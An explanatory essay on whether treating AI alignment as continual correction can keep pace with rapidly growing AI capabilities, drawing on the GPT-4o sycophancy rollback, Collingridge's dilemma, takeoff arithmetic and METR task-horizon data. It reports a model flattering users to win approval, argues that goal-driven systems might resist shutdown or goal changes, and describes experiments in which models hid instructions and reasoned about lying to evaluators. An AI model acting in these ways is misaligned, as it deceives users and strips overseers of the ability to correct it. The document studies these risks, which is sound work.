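# Can alignment as an ongoing process keep up with fast AI progress and superhuman systems?

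## What does it mean to treat alignment as a process?

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the concern, which predates the term, to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. He warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. This is hard with today's chatbots because nobody writes out their behaviour rule by rule. A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, then adjusts it by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The scores stand in for what people want but never match it exactly.

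"What people want" is also vague. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whose list Großmann repeats, distinguishes instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A system can satisfy one of these and fail another, as when an assistant follows an instruction to the letter and harms the interests of the person who gave it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) defines misalignment broadly, as any AI behaviour out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent".

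Researchers also disagree about what alignment is. On the property view, alignment is a feature that a system has or lacks, and people can establish which before they use it. On the process view, alignment is continued correction, in which people and institutions keep finding and fixing what AI systems get wrong for as long as the systems are in use. If alignment is a process, it matters how quickly people can make corrections, since AI keeps changing in the meantime, and whether they can still tell that something has gone wrong.

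### One failure under two descriptions

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, for instance by making answers look better to whoever rates them without improving them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of these changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Tests before release had generally looked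 good, as had a trial with a small number of users, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, applied the property view to a specific case when he told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI's Model Spec, its published specification of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The updated GPT-4o fell short of the Model Spec from the moment its training ended, and the tests did not detect this. On this view, developers need better tests and should hold a model back until it passes them.

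The process view treats alignment as involving more than the model itself. In ChatGPT's case, it includes the users who gave feedback, the staff who read it, the older version that OpenAI could restore, and the sycophancy tests that the company then began adding to its release procedure. On this view, the faulty update was a lapse that the system caught, but later than it should have. Improving the system means detecting problems sooner and acting on them more reliably.

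OpenAI drew both lessons. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, which only makes sense if tests can show something about a model before its release. It also conceded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it spot problems. In practice, then, the two views are usually mixed, but they differ on what a developer can conclude when a model passes a test.

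### Who holds which view

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, states the property view most plainly. MIRI thinks nobody is close to solving alignment, and it wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann reads this as treating alignment as something people settle once and for all, after which development can safely resume, and argues that nobody can solve it in that sense. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* describes a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, making itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively. If this is right, alignment has to be solved first because people would not get a second try.

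Defenders of the process view are a more varied group, and they give different reasons for it. One is that the target of alignment changes. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers and defined value alignment as an ongoing process with two groups of activities. In identification and operationalisation, people express what they value and developers turn it into something a system can act on in a given context. In calibration, people evaluate the running system, report where it departs from what they want, and adjust it. Work alternates between the two because calibration may reveal a value or an affected group that nobody had considered at the start. Since values and contexts change, and people state their values badly to begin with, the paper concludes that even if the first version of a system is properly aligned,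 "this will not last forever".

Their review also exposes a soft spot. The papers they read had neglected calibration, the very stage that makes alignment a process, and most evaluations relied on simulations or theoretical proofs. How often to re-check a system, and what to do on finding it misaligned, they leave as open questions. (Their search stopped at November 2023, so later work may have filled in some of this.)

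AI systems also change one another. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) imagine AI agents, systems that act on someone's behalf, negotiating airspace, routes and supplies after an earthquake. The agents represent a humanitarian organisation, two national governments and a logistics firm. All of them want the aid to arrive, but the humanitarian agent prefers to distribute it by need, the governments' agents put their own citizens first, and the firm's agent tries to keep costs down. Checking any one agent may not reveal what the group will do. Carichon and colleagues therefore call alignment a "dynamic and social process" and reject the idea that a system, once aligned, stays aligned. Their example is a thought experiment, and their argument relies heavily on what social scientists know about human groups.

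LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that it is a category mistake to talk of "solving" alignment. LaCroix borrows the principal-agent problem from economics, in which one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) and cannot see everything the agent does. Misalignment can then arise because the stated objective is a poor proxy for what the principal wants, because the principal lacks information about the agent, or because there are many principals who want different things. These causes compound in predictive policing. Software trained on arrest records learns where police have been active rather than where crime occurs. It sends more police to the same districts, where they make more arrests, and the residents have the least access to ways of correcting it. Better code would not settle whose interests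 count. LaCroix proposes asking whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", and relies on institutions that can keep auditing, contesting and correcting systems to answer that question. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion on technical grounds. They argue that because the models are probabilistic and general-purpose, nobody can list every use and output in order to reach a "fully aligned end state".

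Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, also writes about institutions, but locates them inside the AI system. Chai compares present training, in which a supervisor judges outputs and adjusts the model, to a city that keeps order only by policing every transaction. Chai proposes instead a system of separate modules that compete for computing resources under rules that make aligned behaviour the best strategy for each module. People still decide which modules exist, set the rules of competition and monitor the result. Chai's position is mixed, since it treats robust alignment as necessarily a property of a system's internal organisation but claims only to make misalignment "costly, detectable, and correctable" under human oversight. The argument rests on an analogy with economics and an architecture of Chai's own.

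Developers have a version of the process view that involves fewer institutions. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to arrive in one discontinuous moment. Caution then meant treating each system as more dangerous than it looked, so the company at first withheld its early model GPT-2. It now regards the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, and infers that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one in use, which it calls iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that OpenAI's statement of this view tips the company toward releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reported. The objection also applies beyond OpenAI, because any process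 that learns from use has to let some failures happen, and someone must decide beforehand which failures are tolerable.

### The correction cycle

The correction cycle has five steps: noticing a failure, understanding it, deciding what to do, acting, and checking that the fix worked. Any step can fail even when the others work. The cycle time is how long it takes to complete all five.

| Step | What has to happen | Who mostly does it |
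|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone sees that a system has done something wrong | Users, journalists, the developer's own monitors, outside auditors |
| Understanding | Someone finds the cause | The developer, which holds the training records; auditors, where they have access |
| Deciding | Someone with authority chooses a response | The developer; regulators, legislatures and courts, where they can compel one |
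| Acting | Someone retrains, restricts or withdraws the system | The developer, willingly or under orders |
| Checking | Someone confirms that the failure has stopped | The developer's testers, auditors, regulators, users again |

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode gives dates for most of this. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April 2025. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours and was complete about four days after the release. The company published its explanation of the cause on 2 May.

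Yet some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and the company went ahead because trial users liked the update. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release procedure. A faster warning would not have fixed this, because the weak step was deciding whether to launch.

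The response from outside the company was much slower. On 9 December 2025, a group of state Attorneys General (2025), the chief legal officers of US states, wrote to OpenAI and a dozen other AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs, citing reports that linked chatbots to several deaths. Their demands cover nearly every step in the table. They asked for independent audits that regulators could review, recall procedures with a record of success, direct notice to users who had received harmful outputs, and published timelines for detection and response, such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs. They wanted commitments by 16 January 2026.

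Eight states sued OpenAI later still, on 14 October 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They included Arkansas, Iowa and West Virginia, whose attorneys general had signed the December letter. The suits make a variety of accusations, so they don't show how long the law takes to respond to a single faulty update. Families who say ChatGPT drove people to self-harm or suicide have also sued. Whether the law can hold the company responsible was still unresolved in San Francisco in late 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

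Legislatures often contribute to this process before any particular failure occurs, by setting requirements for developers. For example, OpenAI explains in its Frontier Governance Framework how its safety practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

The public is the least predictable participant. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, some users revolted, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Devoted users had already saved the model from retirement once. People who notice the same behaviour in a system may disagree about whether it is a failure, which is an everyday example of LaCroix's point about many principals.

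### Takeoff, superhuman systems and legibility

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and a rapid takeoff takes months or less. Takeoff speed is easy to confuse with OpenAI's distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress. Continuous progress has no jumps, but it can still be fast enough to fit a decade's advance into six months. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* says that the company's messaging about the expected pace is confusing and that "continuous" needs explaining.

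Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. It is a common reason to expect a rapid takeoff, but predictions about whether the process would accelerate or peter out depend on disputed models of growth.

A superhuman system does better work in some domain than the best human experts can. It may be superhuman in only one domain. Chess programs, for example, have been superhuman for decades but can do nothing else. People can still judge some superhuman work, and anyone who knows the rules of chess can see that a program has won.

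Legibility is the degree to which people can tell what a system did, why, and whether it was good. People may be able to tell one of these without the others. For example, a beginner can see that a chess program won even if a grandmaster can't explain its twentieth move. LaCroix's account of missing information helps distinguish three difficulties. People may be unable to observe what a system is doing, to learn beforehand what it can do, or to verify that a result they can see in full is the one they wanted. Better records would help people observe the system but would help much less with verifying the result.

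### What correction seems to need

Correction seems to need enough time, systems that people can understand well enough, and errors that people can undo. Each cycle of correction should finish before the system, or how people use it, has changed so much that the lesson no longer applies. Iterative deployment depends on this, because learning from the current system helps only as far as the next one resembles it. OpenAI cautions that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

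Failures have to be legible enough for someone to recognise them as failures. Flattery was an easy case because users could see it and needed no training to find it odd. The same users could not have spotted a subtle flaw in a long piece of specialist work, and would have given it a thumbs-up.

OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o because it still had it, but restoring a model does not undo what happened to people in the meantime. The attorneys general objected to companies using residents as "guinea pigs" while they experiment. Carichon and colleagues fear larger consequences that may be irreversible if groups of agents grow too complex before researchers have learned to test them. OpenAI itself says possible failures range from "painful setbacks for humanity" to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", and iterative deployment offers a way to learn from the setbacks.

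## Why might fast or opaque change defeat a process of correction?

OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o within days because users saw the failure and the company still had the older model. The main objection to the process view is that later failures may offer neither advantage, and that AI may change too much in the meantime for the lesson to be of use. The objection has a strand for each of the conditions that correction seems to need:

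1. Continued correction keeps AI in line with human interests only if people can finish a correction cycle while its lesson still applies, can recognise failures, and can undo failures or at least survive them and change the system afterwards.
2. (Time) The institutions that correct AI cannot shorten their cycle time below some minimum.
3. (Time) AI can change a great deal within that minimum.
4. (Time) A correction fitted to an earlier system fails on a much-changed one.
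5. (Legibility) AI systems will do work that people cannot evaluate.
6. (Legibility) People cannot correct a failure that they cannot recognise.
7. (Reversibility) A sufficiently capable system could cause a permanent catastrophe, or stop people from changing it.
8. (Reversibility) People learn to correct a kind of failure only by living through it at least once.
9. So once AI changes fast enough, or becomes opaque or capable enough, continued correction will not keep it in line with human interests.

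Correction needs all three conditions, so a defender of the process view has to answer all three objections, since any one of them would be enough to defeat it. Much depends on whether phrases like "a great deal" are precise enough to support the conclusions drawn from them. Some arithmetic helps in assessing the objection about time.

### Growth during one correction cycle

Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every T months and a correction cycle takes L months. During the cycle, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(L/T), where L/T is the number of doublings. If the doubling time is four months, a law that needs two years to take effect spans six doublings, so the measure grows by a factor of 64 in that time. It grows by a factor of about 1.7 during a three-month audit and about 1.1 during a two-week fix.

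| Doubling time | Growth during a two-week fix | During a three-month audit | During a two-year law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.03 times | 1.2 times | 4 times |
| 7 months | 1.05 times | 1.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 1.1 times | 1.7 times | 64 times |
| 1 month | 1.4 times | 8 times | about 17 million times |

The seven-month row comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which gives seven months as the rough doubling time, in early 2025, of the longest machine-learning tasks that leading models could generally complete. The two-week column hardly changes from row to row, while the two-year column goes from manageable to absurd. Any doubling time in the table is therefore little threat to a developer that can patch its own model within days, but the shorter ones are a threat to a legislature, which can take years to act.

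The formula can also be used to find the longest cycle that would keep up. If a correction stays useful until the measure has grown by a factor of g, the cycle must take less than T × log₂(g), where T is the doubling time. For g = 2, that limit is the doubling time itself. For g = 1.5 and a doubling time of four months, it is about ten weeks. The right value of g differs from one correction to another and can't be calculated from the formula.

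All of this assumes a constant doubling time. If the first doubling took four months and each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, there would be almost nine doublings in two years instead of six, and the factor would be about 400.

The factor of 64 is best read as a measure of how out of date the correctors' picture of AI has become. If it measures the length of tasks, a system at the start could do an hour of a skilled person's work, and one at the end can do 64 hours, or eight working days. People would use the later system quite differently, and a rule that relied on someone checking its work every hour would no longer fit. But the later system need not be 64 times as dangerous. Harm also depends on who uses it, what it has access to and what safeguards surround it, and new capabilities usually take time to spread through an economy. Danger may also rise unevenly. A model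 that can carry out most of the steps in a cyberattack may be nearly harmless until it can carry out the last one, so a single doubling could matter more than the five before it.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know about the harms and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but know too little about what it will do to society. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow", in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Collingridge called this the dilemma of control, and his example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. When the damage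 became plain, too many other things depended on the car for it to be changed easily.

One can write the dilemma as an inequality. Let K be the time until a technology's harms become evident, L the time needed to correct them, and E the time until society depends on the technology too heavily to change it easily. Easy correction then requires K + L < E. Faster adoption shortens E, but it shortens K much less, because some harms take time to appear however quickly a product sells, and it does not shorten L.

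Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gave the difficulty with L its usual name, the pacing problem. He told ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In 2001, a US appeals court ruled in the Microsoft antitrust case on conduct from six years earlier, and remarked that six years was close to an eternity in computing.

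*The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) treats the dilemma as, in a sense, the pacing problem restated. This conflates slow lawmaking with ignorance of a technology's effects, and the two need different remedies. The car took decades to become indispensable, so slow legislators were not the only problem. Even a parliament that could pass a law overnight would not have known in 1908 what to put in it. Faster institutions help with the pacing problem, but only better foresight or earlier evidence helps with ignorance.

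AI policy has had both difficulties at once. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI can go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to act. That is the pacing problem. But Amodei also cites Collingridge to explain why Anthropic did not ask for stricter rules in 2023 and 2024. The company expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take or how to test for them, so early legislation might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. It backed transparency laws first. In 2026, with the risks clearer, it proposed compulsory outside testing and a government power to block or reverse the release of dangerous models. Amodei worries that policymakers' first moves are "at least a year out of step" with the technology, which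 at a four-month doubling time means a factor of eight. (Anthropic would have to follow these rules, and it has a commercial interest in their shape.)

Collingridge himself did not think control was hopeless. He favoured decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes come to light quickly, cost little and are cheap to reverse. Genus and Stirling stress that he also wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to avoid decisions that they could not take in small steps. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, because mistakes with them are slow and expensive to fix. He also thought that competition narrows the options people consider. His view is a forerunner of the process view, but it is more demanding because it asks people to choose their technology partly for how easily they can correct it. The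 AI industry's race to build enormous data centres seems to go against his advice.

Croy (1996) points out a gap in Collingridge's remedy in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and deciding how much to spend requires some idea of how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be. Collingridge denied that anyone could predict this early on. Croy replies that ignorance is rarely total. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car, and between knowing nothing and knowing too late there is usually a middle period in which predictions are partly reliable. Anthropic's change from transparency to binding rules attempts to use that middle period. Fast change undermines correction by shortening it.

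### How much time a takeoff leaves

The time available for correction depends on the speed of takeoff. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three speeds. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and leaves people time to adapt and respond. A moderate one lasts months or years. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, and in that case "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost". People's fate would then depend on preparations they had already made. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use only two classes and count a takeoff of several months as fast, where Bostrom would call it moderate.

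These labels are easier to interpret when compared with how long corrections take. A six-month takeoff leaves time for 13 consecutive two-week fixes or two consecutive three-month audits, but only a quarter of the time needed for a law that takes two years. A three-day takeoff would end before OpenAI could complete a correction like its return to the old GPT-4o.

Bostrom takes the faster takeoff scenarios seriously because of a simple model, described in the online study guide *Superintelligence 6*. In this model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power (the effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). If recalcitrance stays constant and the system itself supplies the effort in proportion to its intelligence, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance falls, or effort rises faster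 than intelligence, the doubling time shrinks. Predicting the speed of takeoff therefore requires estimates of both quantities. One reader, commenting on *Superintelligence 6*, found Bostrom's case for a faster takeoff weak. The reader argued that the most likely reasons for low recalcitrance were stocks of unused hardware and data, which can give only a one-off boost and were probably used up already. A faster takeoff would then depend on a huge increase in effort.

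MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, and their argument doesn't depend on a takeoff within days. They estimate that the research effort AI systems can supply is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort is growing roughly 4% a year. Once AI effort matches human effort, total effort would grow far faster than it ever has. In their model, a century of progress in ten years requires about a 600-fold increase in total effort over the decade, and even their conservative scenario yields a ten-million-fold increase. They still think this compression is more likely than not after accounting for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which would hold back fields such as drug development more than mathematics or computer science.

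To show how faster technological change would affect decisions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening at ten times the speed. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier. The faster pace matters only because people would not speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also imagine technology changing at its real historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

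If technology advanced ten times faster than usual, a law that took two years to pass would take as long, relative to events, as one that takes twenty years does now. This speedup is much smaller than a factor of 64 because it describes technology in general, not the capability of the leading AI systems. It would still undermine learning by trial and error over a human lifetime, which MacAskill and Moorhouse regard as the usual way institutions learn. They do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall.

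### Does a late correction stop working?

Even if AI does change a great deal within one cycle, the time strand still needs premise 4, that a correction fitted to an earlier system fails on a much-changed one. That premise is false as a general claim. Much of what people learn from a failure is not specific to one model, so they need not start again at each doubling. OpenAI can run the sycophancy tests it adopted after the GPT-4o episode on every later model. The ability to restore an old version is just as useful after six doublings as before them, provided somebody keeps that version.

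The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* examines some forty years of experience with Collingridge's dilemma and finds it real but less crippling than its starkest versions imply. Regulators did best where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. A new kind of engine, for example, still emits known pollutants. Rules for cars came only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, but they did catch up. Regulators had more trouble with cases like the thinning of the ozone layer, where a product caused harm in a new way that scientists discovered only after it was in wide use. This suggests that unfamiliar failures defeat correction more than fast change itself does. That is a problem for AI, which the article lists with nanotechnology and climate engineering among loosely defined technologies whose risks depend heavily on how people choose to use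 them.

Existing rules can also let people act without new deliberation. A law may take two years to make, but once it exists a regulator may be able to use it within weeks, and the formula should then use the shorter time. Nobody could fully calculate in advance the risks of systems as complicated as nuclear power and civil aviation, so engineers and regulators built in several independent layers of protection and trained operators to use them. Operators in both industries can therefore respond to a warning without waiting for new legislation. Trigger commitments, which fix in advance what a developer must do if a stated finding occurs, would apply the same idea to AI.

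Standing rules have their own weakness, because someone has to write them before the danger is clear. In 1990 the US Congress tied a schedule of clean-air requirements to the ozone limit then in force. When the regulator changed the limit in 1997, the schedule no longer made sense, and a good deal of litigation followed. A rule that specifies an outcome stays useful longer than one that specifies a number or a technique, but it leaves more to argue about when it is applied.

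A gradual takeoff would also let people practise on weaker systems first. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this would help only if the dangers of a superhuman AI resemble those of, say, an AI twice as capable as a human. The post also suggests that an obviously dangerous leap might alarm people enough to stop it, whereas researchers might take a long series of small steps without examining any of them carefully.

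The premises of the argument about time hold only in a narrower form. Institutions probably need some minimum time to make decisions that require public argument, though some need far longer than others. A late correction tends to fail when it addresses a new kind of failure or was tailored to one system. How often that happens depends on how quickly AI advances and how quickly institutions act.

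### Failures that nobody recognises

Opaque change can defeat correction even when progress is slow, because extra time doesn't help people check work they can't understand. MIRI's *The Problem*, written mainly by Rob Bensinger, argues that training chatbots on human ratings "breaks down completely" once the AI proposes plans or inventions that the raters are not clever enough to understand, because a high score then no longer shows that the work is good. In 2023, when OpenAI announced a team to work on superintelligence, it also acknowledged that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves.

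MIRI doubts that looking inside the system will be enough, since developers train neural networks and do not design their inner workings. It adds that rejecting models whose internal reasoning looks dangerous may train later models to reason in ways that developers cannot detect, which would remove the evidence that correction relies on.

Premise 6, that people cannot correct a failure they cannot recognise, is nearly self-evident. The step from premise 5 to premise 6 is weaker, because people recognise many failures without being able to evaluate the work behind them. Most people who cross a bridge could not check the engineer's calculations, but they would notice if it collapsed. People can find faults by observing consequences, comparing systems or checking parts of the work. Researchers have begun to run experiments on how far such methods let weaker judges supervise stronger systems.

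These methods take time, particularly when people have to wait for consequences. If an audit that used to take three months takes nine because the auditors have to find indirect ways of checking the work, then at a four-month doubling time the growth during the audit rises from 1.7 times to 4.8 times. Waiting is also no use if the first visible consequence is a catastrophe. Croy's point that people in 1908 lacked both the means and the foresight to monitor air pollution from cars applies here too. Legibility depends partly on which instruments people have built, so it is not a fixed property of the AI.

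### The argument from having only one chance

The most radical argument is that developers may be unable to reverse a mistake in a system's goals. This argument is closely associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who both reviewed *The Problem*. *The Problem* argues that to be useful for long and difficult tasks, a system must keep pursuing an objective and find ways around obstacles. A chess program does this on the board, where it keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does. For a system that pursues goals in the wider world, being switched off is an obstacle, and so is having its goals changed, because it would then stop pursuing the original ones. If such a system became powerful before it had the right goals, it would therefore resist correction, and developers could no longer improve it step by step.

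MIRI argues that developers cannot rely on finding a system's faults while it is still weak, for two reasons. First, many of the problems do not arise naturally in systems too weak to be dangerous, so developers have to solve them on the "first critical try". Second, a system's behaviour when it has no chance of taking over is poor evidence of its behaviour when it has one. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse great power from how they play a board game when they know they are being watched. A theory that predicted the dangerous behaviour from the safe behaviour would help, but people could test it only once under the real conditions, and if it were wrong, they would not survive to revise it.

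If both answers are right, the process view fails for such systems no matter how fast institutions become. But both depend on disputed facts. The argument that a system will resist correction applies only if it pursues fixed goals consistently enough to protect them. MIRI grants that systems like ChatGPT do not seem particularly goal-oriented, but expects this to change as companies train AI for longer tasks.

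MIRI's own evidence also counts somewhat against the claim that the problems stay hidden until it is too late. MIRI describes an Anthropic experiment from January 2024 in which a model with secret instructions kept them secret during evaluations and reasoned, incompetently, about when to lie to its evaluators. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, reported similar findings about OpenAI's o1-preview later that year. If deception first appears in a clumsy form, people get some practice at catching it. Anthropic had planted the secret instructions, so its experiment provides little evidence about whether such behaviour arises by itself. MIRI also worries that observers will see the clumsiness and conclude that there is no threat, but in that case the problem would have been visible and people would have failed to respond to it.

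Premise 8, that people learn to correct a kind of failure only by living through it, is too strong. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how biologists in the 1970s, when some experts feared that modified organisms might spread catastrophically, accepted a moratorium on recombinant DNA research until they had assessed the danger and tightened laboratory safety. Airlines and nuclear operators also learn a great deal from minor failures that kill nobody. The article acknowledges that such successes may owe something to luck, and that catching up works only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly. MIRI would add that a reactor does not try to pass its safety inspection. The crux seems to be whether people can learn enough from small failures of weaker AI systems to correct large failures of stronger ones, since a stronger system might hide what it would do.

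MacAskill and Moorhouse list several irreversible steps that people might take themselves, without a hostile superintelligence. One country could claim most of the resources in space while it held a temporary lead. A regime could staff itself with AI systems that are always loyal. Negotiators could hurriedly draft a constitution for a global government, and it might last for a very long time. Dependence is a more ordinary kind of irreversibility. MIRI expects AI to become steadily more entangled with the world economy, so switching it off would do more economic damage every year. As in Collingridge's example of the car, dependence makes reversibility a matter of degree. Most harms from AI, such as those from a flattering chatbot or a badly designed rule, will probably remain reversible with some difficulty for people affected later, though not for those already hurt.

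### From some failures to the whole process

The premises are defensible only as claims that some corrections come too late, some failures escape notice and some harms are permanent. The conclusion is about the whole process, which can miss some failures and still keep AI broadly in line, as courts and hospitals remain useful despite their mistakes. To support that conclusion, a critic needs to identify a failure that would get past the standing rules, the indirect checks and the lessons from weaker systems, and that is serious enough to defeat the whole process. One such failure would be enough if it were permanent, so a good average record would not answer the objection.

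The objection is strongest if people learn only from failures in use and begin each response after the damage appears. If they also decide on responses beforehand, keep old versions and build instruments before they need them, its strength depends on how fast capabilities grow, how fast institutions can move and how much of a superhuman system's work people can check. If a dangerous system could hide its faults until nobody could stop it, even those preparations would have to work the first time.

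## How fast is AI changing, and could it speed up sharply?

The most widely used measure of how fast AI capabilities grow comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. METR rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it, then works out how long a task each model can complete. By recent estimates, that length doubles about every four months. Whether the doubling will speed up depends largely on how much of AI research AI systems can do.

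### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has each model attempt every task six times and checks the runs for cheating. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

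A time horizon of twelve hours refers to how long the tasks take people. Models are typically several times faster on the tasks they get right, so a model with that horizon may work for less than twelve hours. It also can't do everything a person could do in that time. METR's human testers start each task without prior context, as a new hire would. The tasks are also self-contained, with results that a program can score, and models do worse on messier work.

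In its first results, published in March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend.

| Period covered | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using old results for the earliest models) |
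| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Measuring from a later date gives a shorter doubling time, which suggests that progress has sped up. But changing the test's tasks also shortens the doubling time, by about a fifth for the period since 2023, without any change in AI. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the others.

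*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) provides separate evidence of a speed-up. Epoch AI fitted rival curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

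By early 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's test to measure well. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. As Cotra recounted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 soon scored about 12 hours, and by March the forecast already looked too low. The 95% confidence interval for that score ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because too few of the tasks were long enough to tell strong models apart. The results had also become sensitive to small choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

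METR then added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published on 20 November, presents the results. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 100 over a two-year lawmaking process.

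*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. An error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Such errors therefore matter less for comparisons with institutions, because growth during a correction cycle depends only on the doubling time. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

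### Tasks that need judgement

The more open-ended tasks gave less impressive results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A program can't check whether a new research direction is a good choice, or can do so only much later.

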